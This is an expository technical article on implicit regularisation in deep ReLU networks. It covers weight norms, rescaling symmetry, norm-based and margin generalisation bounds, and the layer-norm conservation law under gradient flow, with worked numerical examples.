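# Weight norms and early-layer gradients in deep ReLU networks trained by gradient descent

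## The network, the training rule and the norms

A neural network is a function made of many small units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. In a ReLU network, that function is the rectified linear unit, max(0, z), which returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The weights start as random numbers, and gradient descent adjusts them in small steps until the network's outputs on a set of training examples are close to the correct answers. Such networks often have many more weights than training examples but still predict well on examples not used in training, and nobody has fully explained why. One proposed explanation is that gradient descent keeps the weights small, by some measure, even when the training objective doesn't penalise large ones. Theorists call this kind of preference implicit regularisation. Depth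 complicates the explanation, because the number of layers affects both how the sizes of the layers combine and how strongly training changes the layers nearest the input.

### The network and its loss

In a fully connected network the units stand in layers, and every unit receives all the outputs of the layer before it. Write $W_l$ for the matrix of weights entering layer $l$ and $h_l$ for the outputs of that layer. For an input vector $x$,

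$$h_0 = x, \qquad z_l = W_l h_{l-1}, \qquad h_l = \max(0, z_l) \ \text{ for } l < L, \qquad f(x) = z_L.$$

The last layer applies no ReLU. The depth $L$ is the number of weight layers, and the width $n$ is the number of units in a hidden layer, meaning a layer between input and output. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) instead defines depth as the number of hidden layers, so a network of depth $L$ in that textbook has $L+1$ weight layers. Practical networks usually also add a constant, the bias, to each weighted sum, but the formulas here omit biases.

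The training loss measures how wrong the network is. Given $N$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, it is the average of a loss computed on each example. One such loss is squared error, $\frac{1}{2}(f(x)-y)^2$. For sorting inputs into two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, the usual choice is cross-entropy, $\log(1+e^{-y f(x)})$. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) points out that both can be interpreted in terms of probability. Squared error follows from assuming Gaussian noise in the answers, and cross-entropy from turning the outputs into class probabilities. Squared error reaches zero when $f(x)=y$, but cross-entropy is positive at every finite output. It is about 0.0067 when $y f(x)=5$ and about 0.00005 when $y f(x)=10$, so a network that already classifies every example correctly can always lower its loss by scaling up its outputs.

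Gradient descent collects all the weights into one long vector $w$ and repeats the update

$$w(t+1) = w(t) - \eta \, \nabla \mathrm{Loss}(w(t)),$$

where the gradient $\nabla \mathrm{Loss}$ lists the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight and $\eta$ is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a small random batch of examples at each step. Theorists often study gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights follow the differential equation $dw/dt = -\nabla \mathrm{Loss}(w)$. Results for gradient flow are cleaner than results for real training, and it takes extra work to carry them back to a finite step size.

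### Forward pass, backward signal, weight gradient

A method called backpropagation computes all the derivatives in two sweeps. The forward pass runs through the equations above from input to output and stores every $h_l$. The second sweep runs the other way and computes the backward signal $\delta_l$, the derivative of the network's output with respect to the weighted sums $z_l$ in layer $l$. For a network with a single output,

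$$\delta_L = 1, \qquad \delta_l = D_l W_{l+1}^{\top} \delta_{l+1},$$

where $D_l$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit whose weighted sum is positive and a 0 for each unit that the ReLU has switched off. (At exactly zero the ReLU has no derivative; proofs use a generalised one.)

The weight gradient follows from a simple observation, which Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, also use as a step in their main proof. The weight that connects unit $i$ of layer $l-1$ to unit $k$ of layer $l$ can affect the output only through the sum $z_l[k]$, and changing that weight by a small amount changes the sum by that amount times $h_{l-1}[i]$. So

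$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial W_l[k,i]} = \delta_l[k] \; h_{l-1}[i].$$

The gradient of the network's output with respect to a layer's weights is the outer product of the backward signal from above and the activation from below. Multiplying this by the derivative of the loss with respect to the output ($f(x)-y$ for squared error) and averaging over the examples gives the gradient of the loss.

The simplest deep network makes the distinction between the two quantities plain. Take one unit per layer, one positive weight per layer and a positive input. Every ReLU then passes its input through unchanged and the network is a chain,

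$$f(x) = w_L w_{L-1} \cdots w_1 x.$$

Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, studied training on networks of the form $f(x) = x\,w_1 w_2 \cdots w_L$, where each weight is a single number. The derivative of $f$ with respect to $w_j$ is $x$ times the product of all the other weights. If $x = 1$ and every weight is 0.8, the derivative is $0.8^9 \approx 0.13$ with ten layers and about 0.00002 with fifty. If every weight is 1.25, it is about 7.5 with ten layers.

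In the ten-layer chain with weights of 0.8, the backward signal falls from 1 at the last layer to 0.13 at the first, while the activation entering each layer falls from 1 at the first layer to 0.13 at the last. The weight gradient is the product of the two, which is 0.13 at every layer. So the early layers can have weight gradients as large as those of the late layers even when the backward signal shrinks towards the input. In a chain with unequal weights, the gradient for $w_j$ is $f(x)/w_j$, so the smallest weight has the largest gradient, whatever its position. The chain is much simpler than a real network, whose layers have hundreds of units or more, but the product of the other layers also appears in wide networks. Wang and Ma (2022), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Deep Neural Networks Trained by SGD*, prove that for inputs of length at most one, the gradient with respect to a layer's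 weights is no larger than the product of the other layers' sizes.

### Three ways to measure size

"Size" there means the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has Frobenius norm $\sqrt{9+16+25} = \sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$. It maps the vector $(1,1)$, of length 1.41, to $(3,9)$, of length 9.49, stretching it by a factor of 6.71. No vector is stretched by a larger factor, so the spectral norm is 6.71. The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, and the two are equal when the matrix has rank one, as with the single weights of the chain.

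The distance from initialisation is the Euclidean distance between the trained weights and the random weights that training started from. If $W$ started as $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 4 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$ and ended as $\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$, two entries moved, by 1 and 2, and the distance is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. If it had started as $\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & -5 \end{pmatrix}$ instead, its Frobenius norm would have been 7.07 both before and after training, but the distance would be 10.

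The choice among the three matters more as networks get wider. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, calculate each norm at a standard random initialisation, where the typical entry of an $n \times n$ hidden weight matrix shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. The spectral norm stays roughly constant as $n$ grows, while the Frobenius norm grows like $\sqrt{n}$ because it sums the squares of $n^2$ entries. A very wide network therefore has a large Frobenius norm before training, when its distance from initialisation is zero by definition.

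### Why "the size of the weights" is ambiguous

For any positive $c$, $\max(0, cz)$ equals $c\max(0, z)$. Multiplying every weight by $c$ therefore multiplies the output by $c^L$, one factor for each of the $L$ layers. Functions with this property are called homogeneous. In a ten-layer network, making every weight 10% larger multiplies the output by about 2.6.

By the same property, scaling down one layer can cancel the effect of scaling up another. Suppose the first layer is the matrix $W$ above and the second, final layer is the row $(1, 1)$. For the input $x = (1, 1)$, the hidden outputs are 3 and 9, so $f(x) = 12$. If we double the first layer and halve the second, the hidden outputs become 6 and 18, the final layer adds half of each, and $f(x)$ is still 12. The output stays the same for every other input too, but the sum of the squared weights rises from 52 to 200.5.

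The product of the two layers' Frobenius norms stays at 10 when the rescaling treats a whole layer alike, but it can change when hidden units are rescaled separately. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) describes the full freedom: each hidden unit has its own positive factor, which multiplies the unit's incoming weights (and its bias, if it has one) and divides its outgoing weights. Multiplying only the first hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function the same but raises the product of norms from 10 to about 31. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) notes that rescaling one of two networks can also make the ordinary distance between their weights as large as one likes. Some measures do not change under any of these rescalings,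 such as the path norm, which multiplies the weights along each route from input to output and then combines the products. For measures that do change, a claim that training keeps "the weights" small has no definite meaning unless it specifies the norm.

The rescaling leaves the function unchanged but changes the gradients. *Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2016) gives the rule that multiplying a unit's activation by a factor divides its backward signal by the same factor. In the example, doubling the first layer and halving the second cuts the first layer's gradient in half and doubles the second layer's. Relative to its own size, the first layer now moves a quarter as fast as before, and the second four times as fast. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves the corresponding statement for single units.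 Two networks that start as the same function can therefore end training as different ones. Du and colleagues show that gradient flow preserves the difference between the layers' squared Frobenius norms, which limits how far the imbalance between layers can grow, although a network with one enormous layer and one tiny one could in principle also reach a low loss.

### The puzzle of random labels

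The generalisation gap is the expected loss (or error rate) on new examples minus the loss on the training examples. Classical theory bounds this gap using the network's capacity, which is the richness of the set of functions it can represent. A set too limited to fit arbitrary data cannot fit the training data by accident. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether limited capacity could explain why large networks generalise. They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then again after replacing every label with a random one.

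| Network, trained without weight decay or random cropping | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, three hidden layers of 512 units | true | 100.0% | 52.39% |
| Same | random | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Inception (convolutional) | true | 100.0% | 85.75% |
| Same | random | 100.0% | 9.78% |

The fully connected network has about 1.7 million weights. Trained on photographs with their true labels, it fits the training set perfectly and classifies about 52% of the test set correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Trained on random labels with the same architecture and settings, it still fits the training set perfectly, but the gap between training and test accuracy widens from 48 points to 90. Adding weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, barely changes test accuracy on the true labels, which becomes 53.35%. Zhang and colleagues also show by construction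 that a two-layer ReLU network with $2N+d$ weights can reproduce any labelling of $N$ points in $d$ dimensions.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why the classical account, as it stands, cannot be defended by saying that gradient descent reaches only a small part of what the architecture can represent. If gradient descent could reach only a limited set of functions whatever the dataset, training on random labels would leave a high training error, and it does not.

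Neyshabur (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, assigns each network a complexity measure, such as a norm of its weights, and asks how rich the set of networks below a given level is. If training on true labels ends at a low level and training on random labels at a high one, the two trained networks belong to sets of different richness, and the random-label experiment no longer contradicts the theory. Sterkenburg and colleagues are wary of this general type of explanation. In their view, the theorems support a preference for simple classes, but no theorem shows that a simple individual network will generalise. Their objection is stronger against an explanation that only cites small weights than against a proof that the networks below a given norm form a class of low capacity, provided that training does end up in that class. No norm can remove the part of the generalisation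 gap that comes from unavoidable errors. If even the best possible classifier errs on 10% of new examples, a network with no training errors has a gap of at least 10 percentage points.

Wilson thinks the mystery is overblown. He reproduces the pattern with a 150th-order polynomial that has heavier penalties on its higher-order coefficients, and that fits structured data sensibly but can also fit pure noise. In his view, a flexible model with a mild bias toward simple solutions is enough to explain this, and older theory already covers it. But his polynomial has a penalty written into its loss. A network trained without one must get the bias from somewhere else, and whether gradient descent supplies it is disputed.

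In linear least-squares regression with more weights than examples, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent started at zero converges to the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. Each step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights stay in the space those inputs span, and the smallest-norm fit is the only perfect fit in that space. Petersen and Zech show that training leaves any part of the starting point outside that space unchanged, so from any starting point, gradient descent converges to the nearest perfect fit.

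A ReLU network is not linear in its weights, so this argument does not carry over. The first question is therefore whether gradient descent on a deep ReLU network keeps some norm small, and if so, which norm, under which loss and from which starting point. The second question is what gradient reaches the early layers. Training can change a layer only through its weight gradient, so this determines how far the early layers move from their random initial values, and therefore what kind of function the trained network computes. Both questions bear on the generalisation gap, because generalisation bounds for deep networks typically multiply the layers' norms together. In Wang and Ma's bound, for example, the weight norm that builds up along the training path is raised to a power proportional to depth, so modest weight growth that would be harmless in a two-layer network can make the bound useless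 for a twenty-layer one.

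## How weight norms enter a generalisation bound

A norm-based bound gives one upper limit on the generalisation gap for every network in a set, such as all networks of one architecture whose layer norms stay below fixed values. It applies to the trained network only if that network is in the set.

### Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can fit noise. Keep the training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$, discard their labels, and toss a fair coin for each input to get a sign $\epsilon_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$. Then look for the function in the set $\mathcal{F}$ whose outputs agree best with the signs. The complexity is the average of that best agreement over all coin tosses:

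$$\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\epsilon_i f(x_i)\right].$$

A set containing one function has complexity 0, because the random signs cancel on average. If the outputs lie between $-1$ and $1$ and the set can reproduce every pattern of signs, the complexity is 1. For ReLU networks with no limit on their weights, the complexity is infinite, because scaling up the weights increases the agreement without limit.

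*A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (2019) gives the standard link to generalisation. Suppose the loss never exceeds 1 in size and never changes by more than the network's output does. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set, every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ satisfies

$$\text{test loss} \;\le\; \text{training loss} + 2\,\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{F}) + 4\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{N}}.$$

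With 50,000 training examples and $\delta = 0.01$, the last term is about 0.044, so the bound depends almost entirely on $\mathcal{R}$. If $\mathcal{R}$ is 1, the bound is vacuous, because it allows a gap of 2 when the loss can't exceed 1.

Rademacher complexity also gives a lower bound on the worst gap in a set of networks. The review *Deep learning* (2021) shows that for losses between 0 and 1, the expected worst gap is at least half the Rademacher complexity of the losses, minus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$. The complexity is therefore a fair estimate of the worst gap in the set, but it can be far larger than the gap of the network that training picks.

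Linear functions show how a weight limit helps. Let $f(x) = w\cdot x$ with $\|w\|\le M$ and inputs of length at most $B$. The best $w$ points along the vector $\sum_i \epsilon_i x_i$, so the complexity is $M/N$ times the average length of that vector. The squared length is a sum of $N$ squared input lengths plus cross terms, and the cross terms average to zero because the signs are independent. The average length is therefore at most $B\sqrt{N}$, and

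$$\mathcal{R} \le \frac{MB}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The number of weights doesn't appear in the bound, so a linear function with a million weights gets the same bound as one with ten weights if both have norm 10.

The theorem requires the limit $M$ to be fixed before the data are seen, but ordinary training does not enforce such a limit. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, describe the usual fix: apply the theorem at once to a series of limits, each double the last, and then use the smallest one that the trained weights satisfy. This loosens the bound slightly.

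### Peeling off the layers

For a deep network, the same calculation runs one layer at a time. Let $M_l$ be the limit on the Frobenius norm of layer $l$, and let $\phi$ be the ReLU. The last layer is a single row of weights, so the linear argument applies directly. It gives $M_L$ times the length of $\sum_i \epsilon_i h_{L-1}(x_i)$, where $h_{L-1}$ is the output of the layer below.

The layer below is a matrix $W$ with rows $w_j$, one per unit, acting on the output $h$ of the layer under it. Because the ReLU is homogeneous, each row's length comes out in front:

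$$\Big\|\sum_i \epsilon_i\,\phi(W h(x_i))\Big\|^2 = \sum_j \|w_j\|^2 \Big(\sum_i \epsilon_i\,\phi(\hat w_j\cdot h(x_i))\Big)^2,$$

where $\hat w_j$ is the direction of $w_j$. The Frobenius limit fixes the total of the $\|w_j\|^2$. The sum is largest when one row, pointing in the best direction, has the whole budget and every other row is zero. By this measure a layer of a thousand units is no richer than a single unit with the same norm, which is why the width drops out.

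One obstacle remains, the ReLU around the surviving row. A standard result, the contraction principle, allows its removal at the price of a factor of 2. The linear argument then takes out $M_{L-1}$, and the process repeats on the next layer down. At the bottom only the inputs are left, and the result is

$$\mathcal{R} \le \frac{B\,2^{L}\prod_{l=1}^{L} M_l}{\sqrt{N}}$$

up to a constant. Golowich and colleagues quote the bound from *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (2015) in this form.

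The factor $2^L$ is a nuisance, since at twenty layers it is about a million even if every layer has norm 1. The 2 in the contraction step is generally unavoidable, but Golowich and colleagues found a way to stop the 2s from multiplying the final answer. They take the exponential of the quantity before peeling and the logarithm afterwards. Each layer still contributes a 2, but inside the logarithm. With $M$ for the product of the $M_l$ and any positive $\lambda$,

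$$N\mathcal{R} \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\Big(2^L\,\mathbb{E}\exp\big(\lambda M \big\|\textstyle\sum_i\epsilon_i x_i\big\|\big)\Big) \le \frac{L\log 2}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda M^2B^2N}{2} + MB\sqrt{N}.$$

A small $\lambda$ inflates the first term and a large $\lambda$ the second. The best compromise gives

$$\mathcal{R} \le \frac{B\left(\sqrt{2L\log 2}+1\right)\prod_{l=1}^{L} M_l}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

At twenty layers the explicit depth factor is now 6.3.

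Even this depth factor may be unnecessary. A network with one unit per hidden layer, however deep, computes the same function as a single ReLU unit whose weight vector has the product of the layers' norms as its length. The complexity of such networks therefore can't depend on depth once the product is fixed. Golowich and colleagues prove a bound with no explicit depth factor for networks of any width. They show that if the product of Frobenius norms is limited and the network still computes something non-trivial, at least one layer must be close to a rank-one matrix. Replacing that layer with an exactly rank-one matrix hardly changes the function, and a network with a rank-one layer is a shallower network followed by a function of one variable. Sellke (2023) notes in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* that this bound improves more slowly with more data. It shrinks like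 $N^{-1/4}$ instead of $N^{-1/2}$, so at 50,000 examples it is tighter only for networks more than about 220 layers deep.

None of this changes the product of the norms. Golowich and colleagues point out that if every layer has a Frobenius norm of at least 2, the product alone is at least $2^L$.

### Margins and the spectral versions

In classification, the margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Margin bounds replace the training error with the fraction of training examples whose margin is below some threshold $\gamma$, which lets them divide the complexity term by $\gamma$.

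This division makes the bound sensible for homogeneous networks, because scaling up all the weights multiplies the margins and the product of norms by the same factor. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shows that without the norms, scaling up the weights could make the margins arbitrarily large and push the bound to zero without changing any predictions.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, use a different proof, which leads to spectral norms. Instead of peeling, they replace the infinite set of possible matrices in each layer by a finite list, chosen so that every allowed matrix has a close match on the list. The error from using the match in layer $l$ passes through all the layers above, and each can stretch it by at most its spectral norm. Hence the product of spectral norms. The number of listed networks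 is the product of the lengths of the lists, and since the bound depends on the logarithm of that number, the layers' own contributions add up rather than multiply. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the complexity term is

$$\frac{B}{\gamma\sqrt N}\left(\prod_{l=1}^{L}\|W_l\|_2\right)\left(\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\frac{D_l}{\|W_l\|_2}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2},$$

where $\|W_l\|_2$ is the spectral norm. $D_l$ measures how far the layer is from a reference matrix that must be fixed before seeing the data: for each unit, take the Euclidean distance between its incoming weights and the reference, and add these distances over the units. The reference can be zero. It can also be the random initial weights, since they don't depend on the data, and then $D_l$ is a distance from initialisation. Because $D_l$ adds distances without squaring them, it can be much larger than the Frobenius distance.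 If all $n$ units move equally far, it is larger by a factor of $\sqrt n$. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) makes this complaint, that the gap between the two norms grows without limit as the matrices get bigger.

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reach a similar formula by adding noise to the weights. PAC-Bayes theory bounds the error of a randomly perturbed network by how far the distribution of its weights lies from a "prior" distribution fixed in advance. The more noise the network tolerates, the cheaper this distance becomes. They prove that perturbing layer $l$ by a matrix $U_l$, with $\|U_l\|_2 \le \|W_l\|_2/L$, changes the output by at most

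$$e\,B\prod_{l=1}^{L}\|W_l\|_2\;\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{\|U_l\|_2}{\|W_l\|_2}.$$

If the noise changes the network's output by little compared with the margin, it flips no predictions. Their prior is centred at zero, so their theorem contains the Frobenius norms of the weights. Bartlett and colleagues give a version that replaces these norms with the Frobenius distance from a reference matrix, and show that it never improves on their own bound.

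| Bound | Factor multiplying $B/(\gamma\sqrt N)$, without constants and logarithms | Explicit effect of depth |
|---|---|---|
| *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* | $2^L\prod_l\lVert W_l\rVert_F$ | $2^L$ |
| Golowich and colleagues | $\sqrt{L}\,\prod_l\lVert W_l\rVert_F$ | $\sqrt L$ |
| Bartlett and colleagues | $\prod_l\lVert W_l\rVert_2\,\big(\sum_l (D_l/\lVert W_l\rVert_2)^{2/3}\big)^{3/2}$ | at least $L^{3/2}$ with reference zero |
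| Neyshabur and colleagues | $L\sqrt n\,\prod_l\lVert W_l\rVert_2\,\big(\sum_l \lVert W_l\rVert_F^2/\lVert W_l\rVert_2^2\big)^{1/2}$ | at least $L^{3/2}$ |

Every bound in the table also depends implicitly on depth, because the product of layer norms grows exponentially with the number of layers whenever the typical norm exceeds one. Golowich and colleagues calculate that, because of the $L^{3/2}$ factor, the bound of Bartlett and colleagues (with reference zero) becomes trivial once $L$ passes roughly $N^{1/3}$, even if the product of spectral norms stays constant. With 50,000 examples, that is about 37 layers.

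A better proof cannot remove the product if it uses only a norm limit on each layer. Bartlett and colleagues prove a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity that grows with the product of spectral norms, and Golowich and colleagues prove one for the product of Frobenius norms. Golowich and colleagues also show that with spectral limits alone, a factor of $\sqrt n$ is unavoidable. In *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, Nong and Ledent (2026) argue that lower bounds based on spectral norms mostly reflect the scale of the network's output, which a large product can inflate even in a very simple network. They leave open the case where the spectral norms are near one or the loss is bounded. Their argument seems right, and it suggests that better bounds are likely to come from using more information about the weights than one norm per layer.

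### An untrained network of width 1024

A standard starting point for ReLU networks is to draw the weights independently at random with mean zero and variance $2/n$, where $n$ is the layer width. In a square hidden layer with $n=1024$, the squared entries then sum to about $n^2\cdot 2/n = 2n = 2048$, so the layer's Frobenius norm is about 45. By random matrix theory, the matrix's largest stretch factor is near $2\sqrt n$ times the standard deviation of an entry, or $2\sqrt2\approx 2.8$.

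| Number of square layers | Product of Frobenius norms | Product of spectral norms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 93,000 | 23 |
| 5 | 190 million | 181 |
| 10 | $3.6\times10^{16}$ | 33,000 |

*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) converts the 2015 bound into a capacity proportional to $\prod_l 4\|W_l\|_F^2/\gamma^2$, which is roughly the number of training examples the bound requires. Each extra layer of width 1024 therefore multiplies this number by about 8,000 at random initialisation.

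A random layer followed by a ReLU leaves its input's length about the same on average. The spectral norm allows for a stretch of 2.8 because the layer does stretch some input direction that much. The Frobenius norm allows for a stretch of 45 because a matrix with that norm could have all its weight in one row, and it would then stretch some input by a factor of 45. The peeling argument is always based on that worst case. A random matrix is about as far from it as a matrix can be, since it spreads its norm over a thousand directions.

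The spectral product is much smaller, but it is only part of the spectral bounds. For five such layers, inputs of length 1, a margin of 1 and 50,000 examples, Golowich and colleagues' bound gives a complexity of about 3 million. With the reference at zero, each unit's incoming weights have length 1.41, so $D_l$ is about 1,450, and Bartlett and colleagues' formula gives about 4,600. Neyshabur and colleagues' formula gives the same number because all the units here have about the same incoming norm. Most of the 4,600 comes from the random weights, which contain no information about the data.

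Setting the reference to the initial weights removes exactly this part. $D_l$ is then zero before training, and so is the complexity term, as it should be, because a network chosen without looking at the data can't have overfitted it. The complexity term grows quickly as training moves the weights. If training moves every unit's incoming weights by 0.1, about 7% of their length, and leaves the spectral norms unchanged, $D_l$ becomes about 100 and the complexity term about 330.

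This is partly because the margin is 1, which is small for a network whose spectral norms multiply to 181. Even if the margin were as large as the spectral norms permit, the two spectral formulas with the reference at zero would still give about 26, while the classical bound that counts weights, roughly $Ln/\sqrt N$, gives 23. Neyshabur and colleagues likewise say that norm-based bounds can be expected to beat weight counting only for matrices with some special structure, such as many similar units or low rank, and not for unstructured random matrices.

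### Using more than one number per layer

Three recent refinements are designed to exploit such structure. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, address a flaw in the Frobenius product. Suppose every layer has rank $r$, stretches $r$ directions by 1 and maps the rest to zero. Each layer then has spectral norm 1 but squared Frobenius norm $r$, so the Frobenius bound requires on the order of $r^L$ examples. They instead measure each layer by the sum of its singular values (its stretch factors along perpendicular directions) raised to a power $p$. As $p$ goes to zero, this sum becomes the rank, and the required number of examples becomes about $nrL^2$, up to logarithms. For five layers of width 1024 and rank 10, that is about 256,000 examples, compared with 26 million for full-rank layers. The result covers linear, fully connected and convolutional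 networks, but it helps only if the trained matrices are close to low rank.

Nong and Ledent do the same for individual connections. They split each weight matrix into a few large entries, which they count, and many small ones, which they handle through their size. If most weights are exactly zero, the gap shrinks like

$$\sqrt{\frac{L}{N}\times(\text{number of non-zero weights})}.$$

In the five-layer example, keeping 1% of the weights would again mean about 260,000 examples. Their theorems also cover convolutional networks.

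Both methods let the user choose $p$ after training. If all layers use the same $p$, the product of spectral norms enters the gap raised to the power $p/(p+2)$. A product of 181 then contributes a factor of 5.7 at $p=1$ and 1.3 at $p=0.1$. Lowering $p$ weakens the exponential dependence on depth, but it also brings the formula closer to counting weights (or ranks), so the gain depends on how many of them are negligible. Nong and Ledent find in experiments that their bounds grow more slowly with architecture size than earlier ones when networks are heavily overparameterised.

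Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, keep the distance from initialisation and change how to measure it. For a network with one hidden layer, output weights $v_{kj}$ and hidden units with incoming weights $w_j$, which start at $w_j^{(0)}$, they use

$$\kappa = \sum_{j}\sum_{k}|v_{kj}|\,\big\|w_j - w_j^{(0)}\big\|.$$

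A unit that moved a long way adds little to the bound if the output layer barely uses it. The product of the two layers' Frobenius norms doesn't account for this pairing, and with a single output it is never smaller than the unit-by-unit measure. Their bound also has a second term for what the output layer can do with the random initial features, and it depends on the width only through a logarithm, apart from what the norms themselves contribute. A lower bound matches it up to a constant factor. In their experiments the bound falls below 1 on heavily overparameterised networks, so it isn't vacuous. But the result covers only one hidden layer, where no long product of norms can arise, and extending it to deep networks would mean dealing with that product.

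### What norm control would have to deliver

All these theorems apply to whatever network training returns, but none explains why training should return one with small norms. *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* makes this point about norm bounds generally, and Bartlett and colleagues list it as an open problem to show that stochastic gradient descent finds large margins on standard networks. In classification, the bounds allow the norms to grow as long as the margins grow as fast as the product of the norms. In regression with squared error, the targets fix the scale of the output, so the product itself has to stay small.

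For the weight term in the bound of Golowich and colleagues to certify a generalisation gap of ten percentage points with 50,000 examples, $B\prod_l\|W_l\|_F/\gamma$ must be at most about 3.1 for five layers and about 2.4 for ten. The network's outputs can't be larger than $B\prod_l\|W_l\|_2$, so $\gamma$ can't be much larger than that either. The Frobenius norm of a typical layer may therefore exceed its spectral norm by only about 25% at five layers and 9% at ten. At initialisation, the Frobenius norm is sixteen times the spectral norm. Gradient descent would have to bring nearly every layer close to a rank-one matrix, and keeping the weights near their starting size would not achieve this.

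The spectral bound with the initial weights as reference is less restrictive. The size of the random part doesn't matter, provided that the margin is comparable to the product of spectral norms and the weights have barely moved. For the same ten points at five layers, and before constants and logarithms, $D_l$ must be no more than about twice the layer's spectral norm, or 5.7 in the example. This allows the incoming weights of all 1024 units in each layer to move by 0.4% of their initial length, or those of four units to move by their whole initial length if the other 1020 don't move.

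## Why gradient descent keeps the layers' norms in step

Even without a weight penalty, homogeneity ties the layers' norms to one another by an exact rule during training, at least in the limit of small steps. This rule doesn't limit how large the norms become.

### An identity that holds at every layer

Take a ReLU network with a single output and no biases. Write $\langle A,B\rangle$ for the inner product of two matrices of the same shape, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For every layer $l$ and every input $x$,

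$$\Big\langle W_l,\frac{\partial f}{\partial W_l}\Big\rangle=f(x).$$

The proof needs only the forward and backward passes. The weight gradient has entries $\delta_l[k]\,h_{l-1}[i]$. Multiplying each entry by $W_l[k,i]$ and summing over $i$ turns the activations into the weighted sum $z_l[k]$, so the inner product equals $\delta_l\cdot z_l$. The backward recursion then shows that neighbouring layers share the same value:

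$$\delta_l\cdot z_l=(D_lW_{l+1}^{\top}\delta_{l+1})\cdot z_l=\delta_{l+1}\cdot(W_{l+1}D_lz_l)=\delta_{l+1}\cdot(W_{l+1}h_l)=\delta_{l+1}\cdot z_{l+1}.$$

The third step uses $D_lz_l=h_l$, which holds because the ReLU keeps the positive entries of $z_l$ and sets the negative ones to zero. Entries equal to zero contribute nothing, whichever derivative we choose there. At the last layer $\delta_L=1$ and $z_L=f(x)$, so the shared value is $f(x)$.

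The two-layer example from the first section, with first layer $\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$ and final row $(1,1)$, gives the output 12 on the input $(1,1)$. All four entries of the first layer's gradient are 1, so the inner product of that layer's weights with their gradient is $3+0+4+5=12$. The last layer's gradient is $(3,9)$, and its inner product with the weights $(1,1)$ is $3+9=12$. Wang and Ma also state the identity for convolutional layers, and build their generalisation bound on it.

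### The conservation law

Under gradient flow the weights of layer $l$ move at the rate $-\partial\,\mathrm{Loss}/\partial W_l$. Write $\ell_i'$ for the derivative of the loss on example $i$ with respect to the network's output. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|W_l\|_F^2=2\Big\langle W_l,\frac{dW_l}{dt}\Big\rangle=-\frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i'\Big\langle W_l,\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial W_l}\Big\rangle=-\frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i'\,f(x_i).$$

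The right-hand side doesn't contain $l$, so every layer's squared Frobenius norm changes at the same rate, and the difference between any two stays constant throughout training. Du and colleagues proved this for any differentiable loss, any dataset and any number of outputs.

Their main theorem is that gradient flow also conserves, for each hidden unit, the squared length of its incoming weights minus the squared length of its outgoing weights. For unit $i$ of layer $l$, the inner product of the incoming weights with their gradient is $\delta_l[i]\,z_l[i]$. For the outgoing weights, it is $h_l[i]$ times the $i$-th entry of $W_{l+1}^{\top}\delta_{l+1}$. The two are equal because the ReLU multiplies $z_l[i]$ in the forward pass and the signal in the backward pass by the same 0 or 1, so the two squared lengths change at the same rate. Summing over the units of a layer gives the result for layers.

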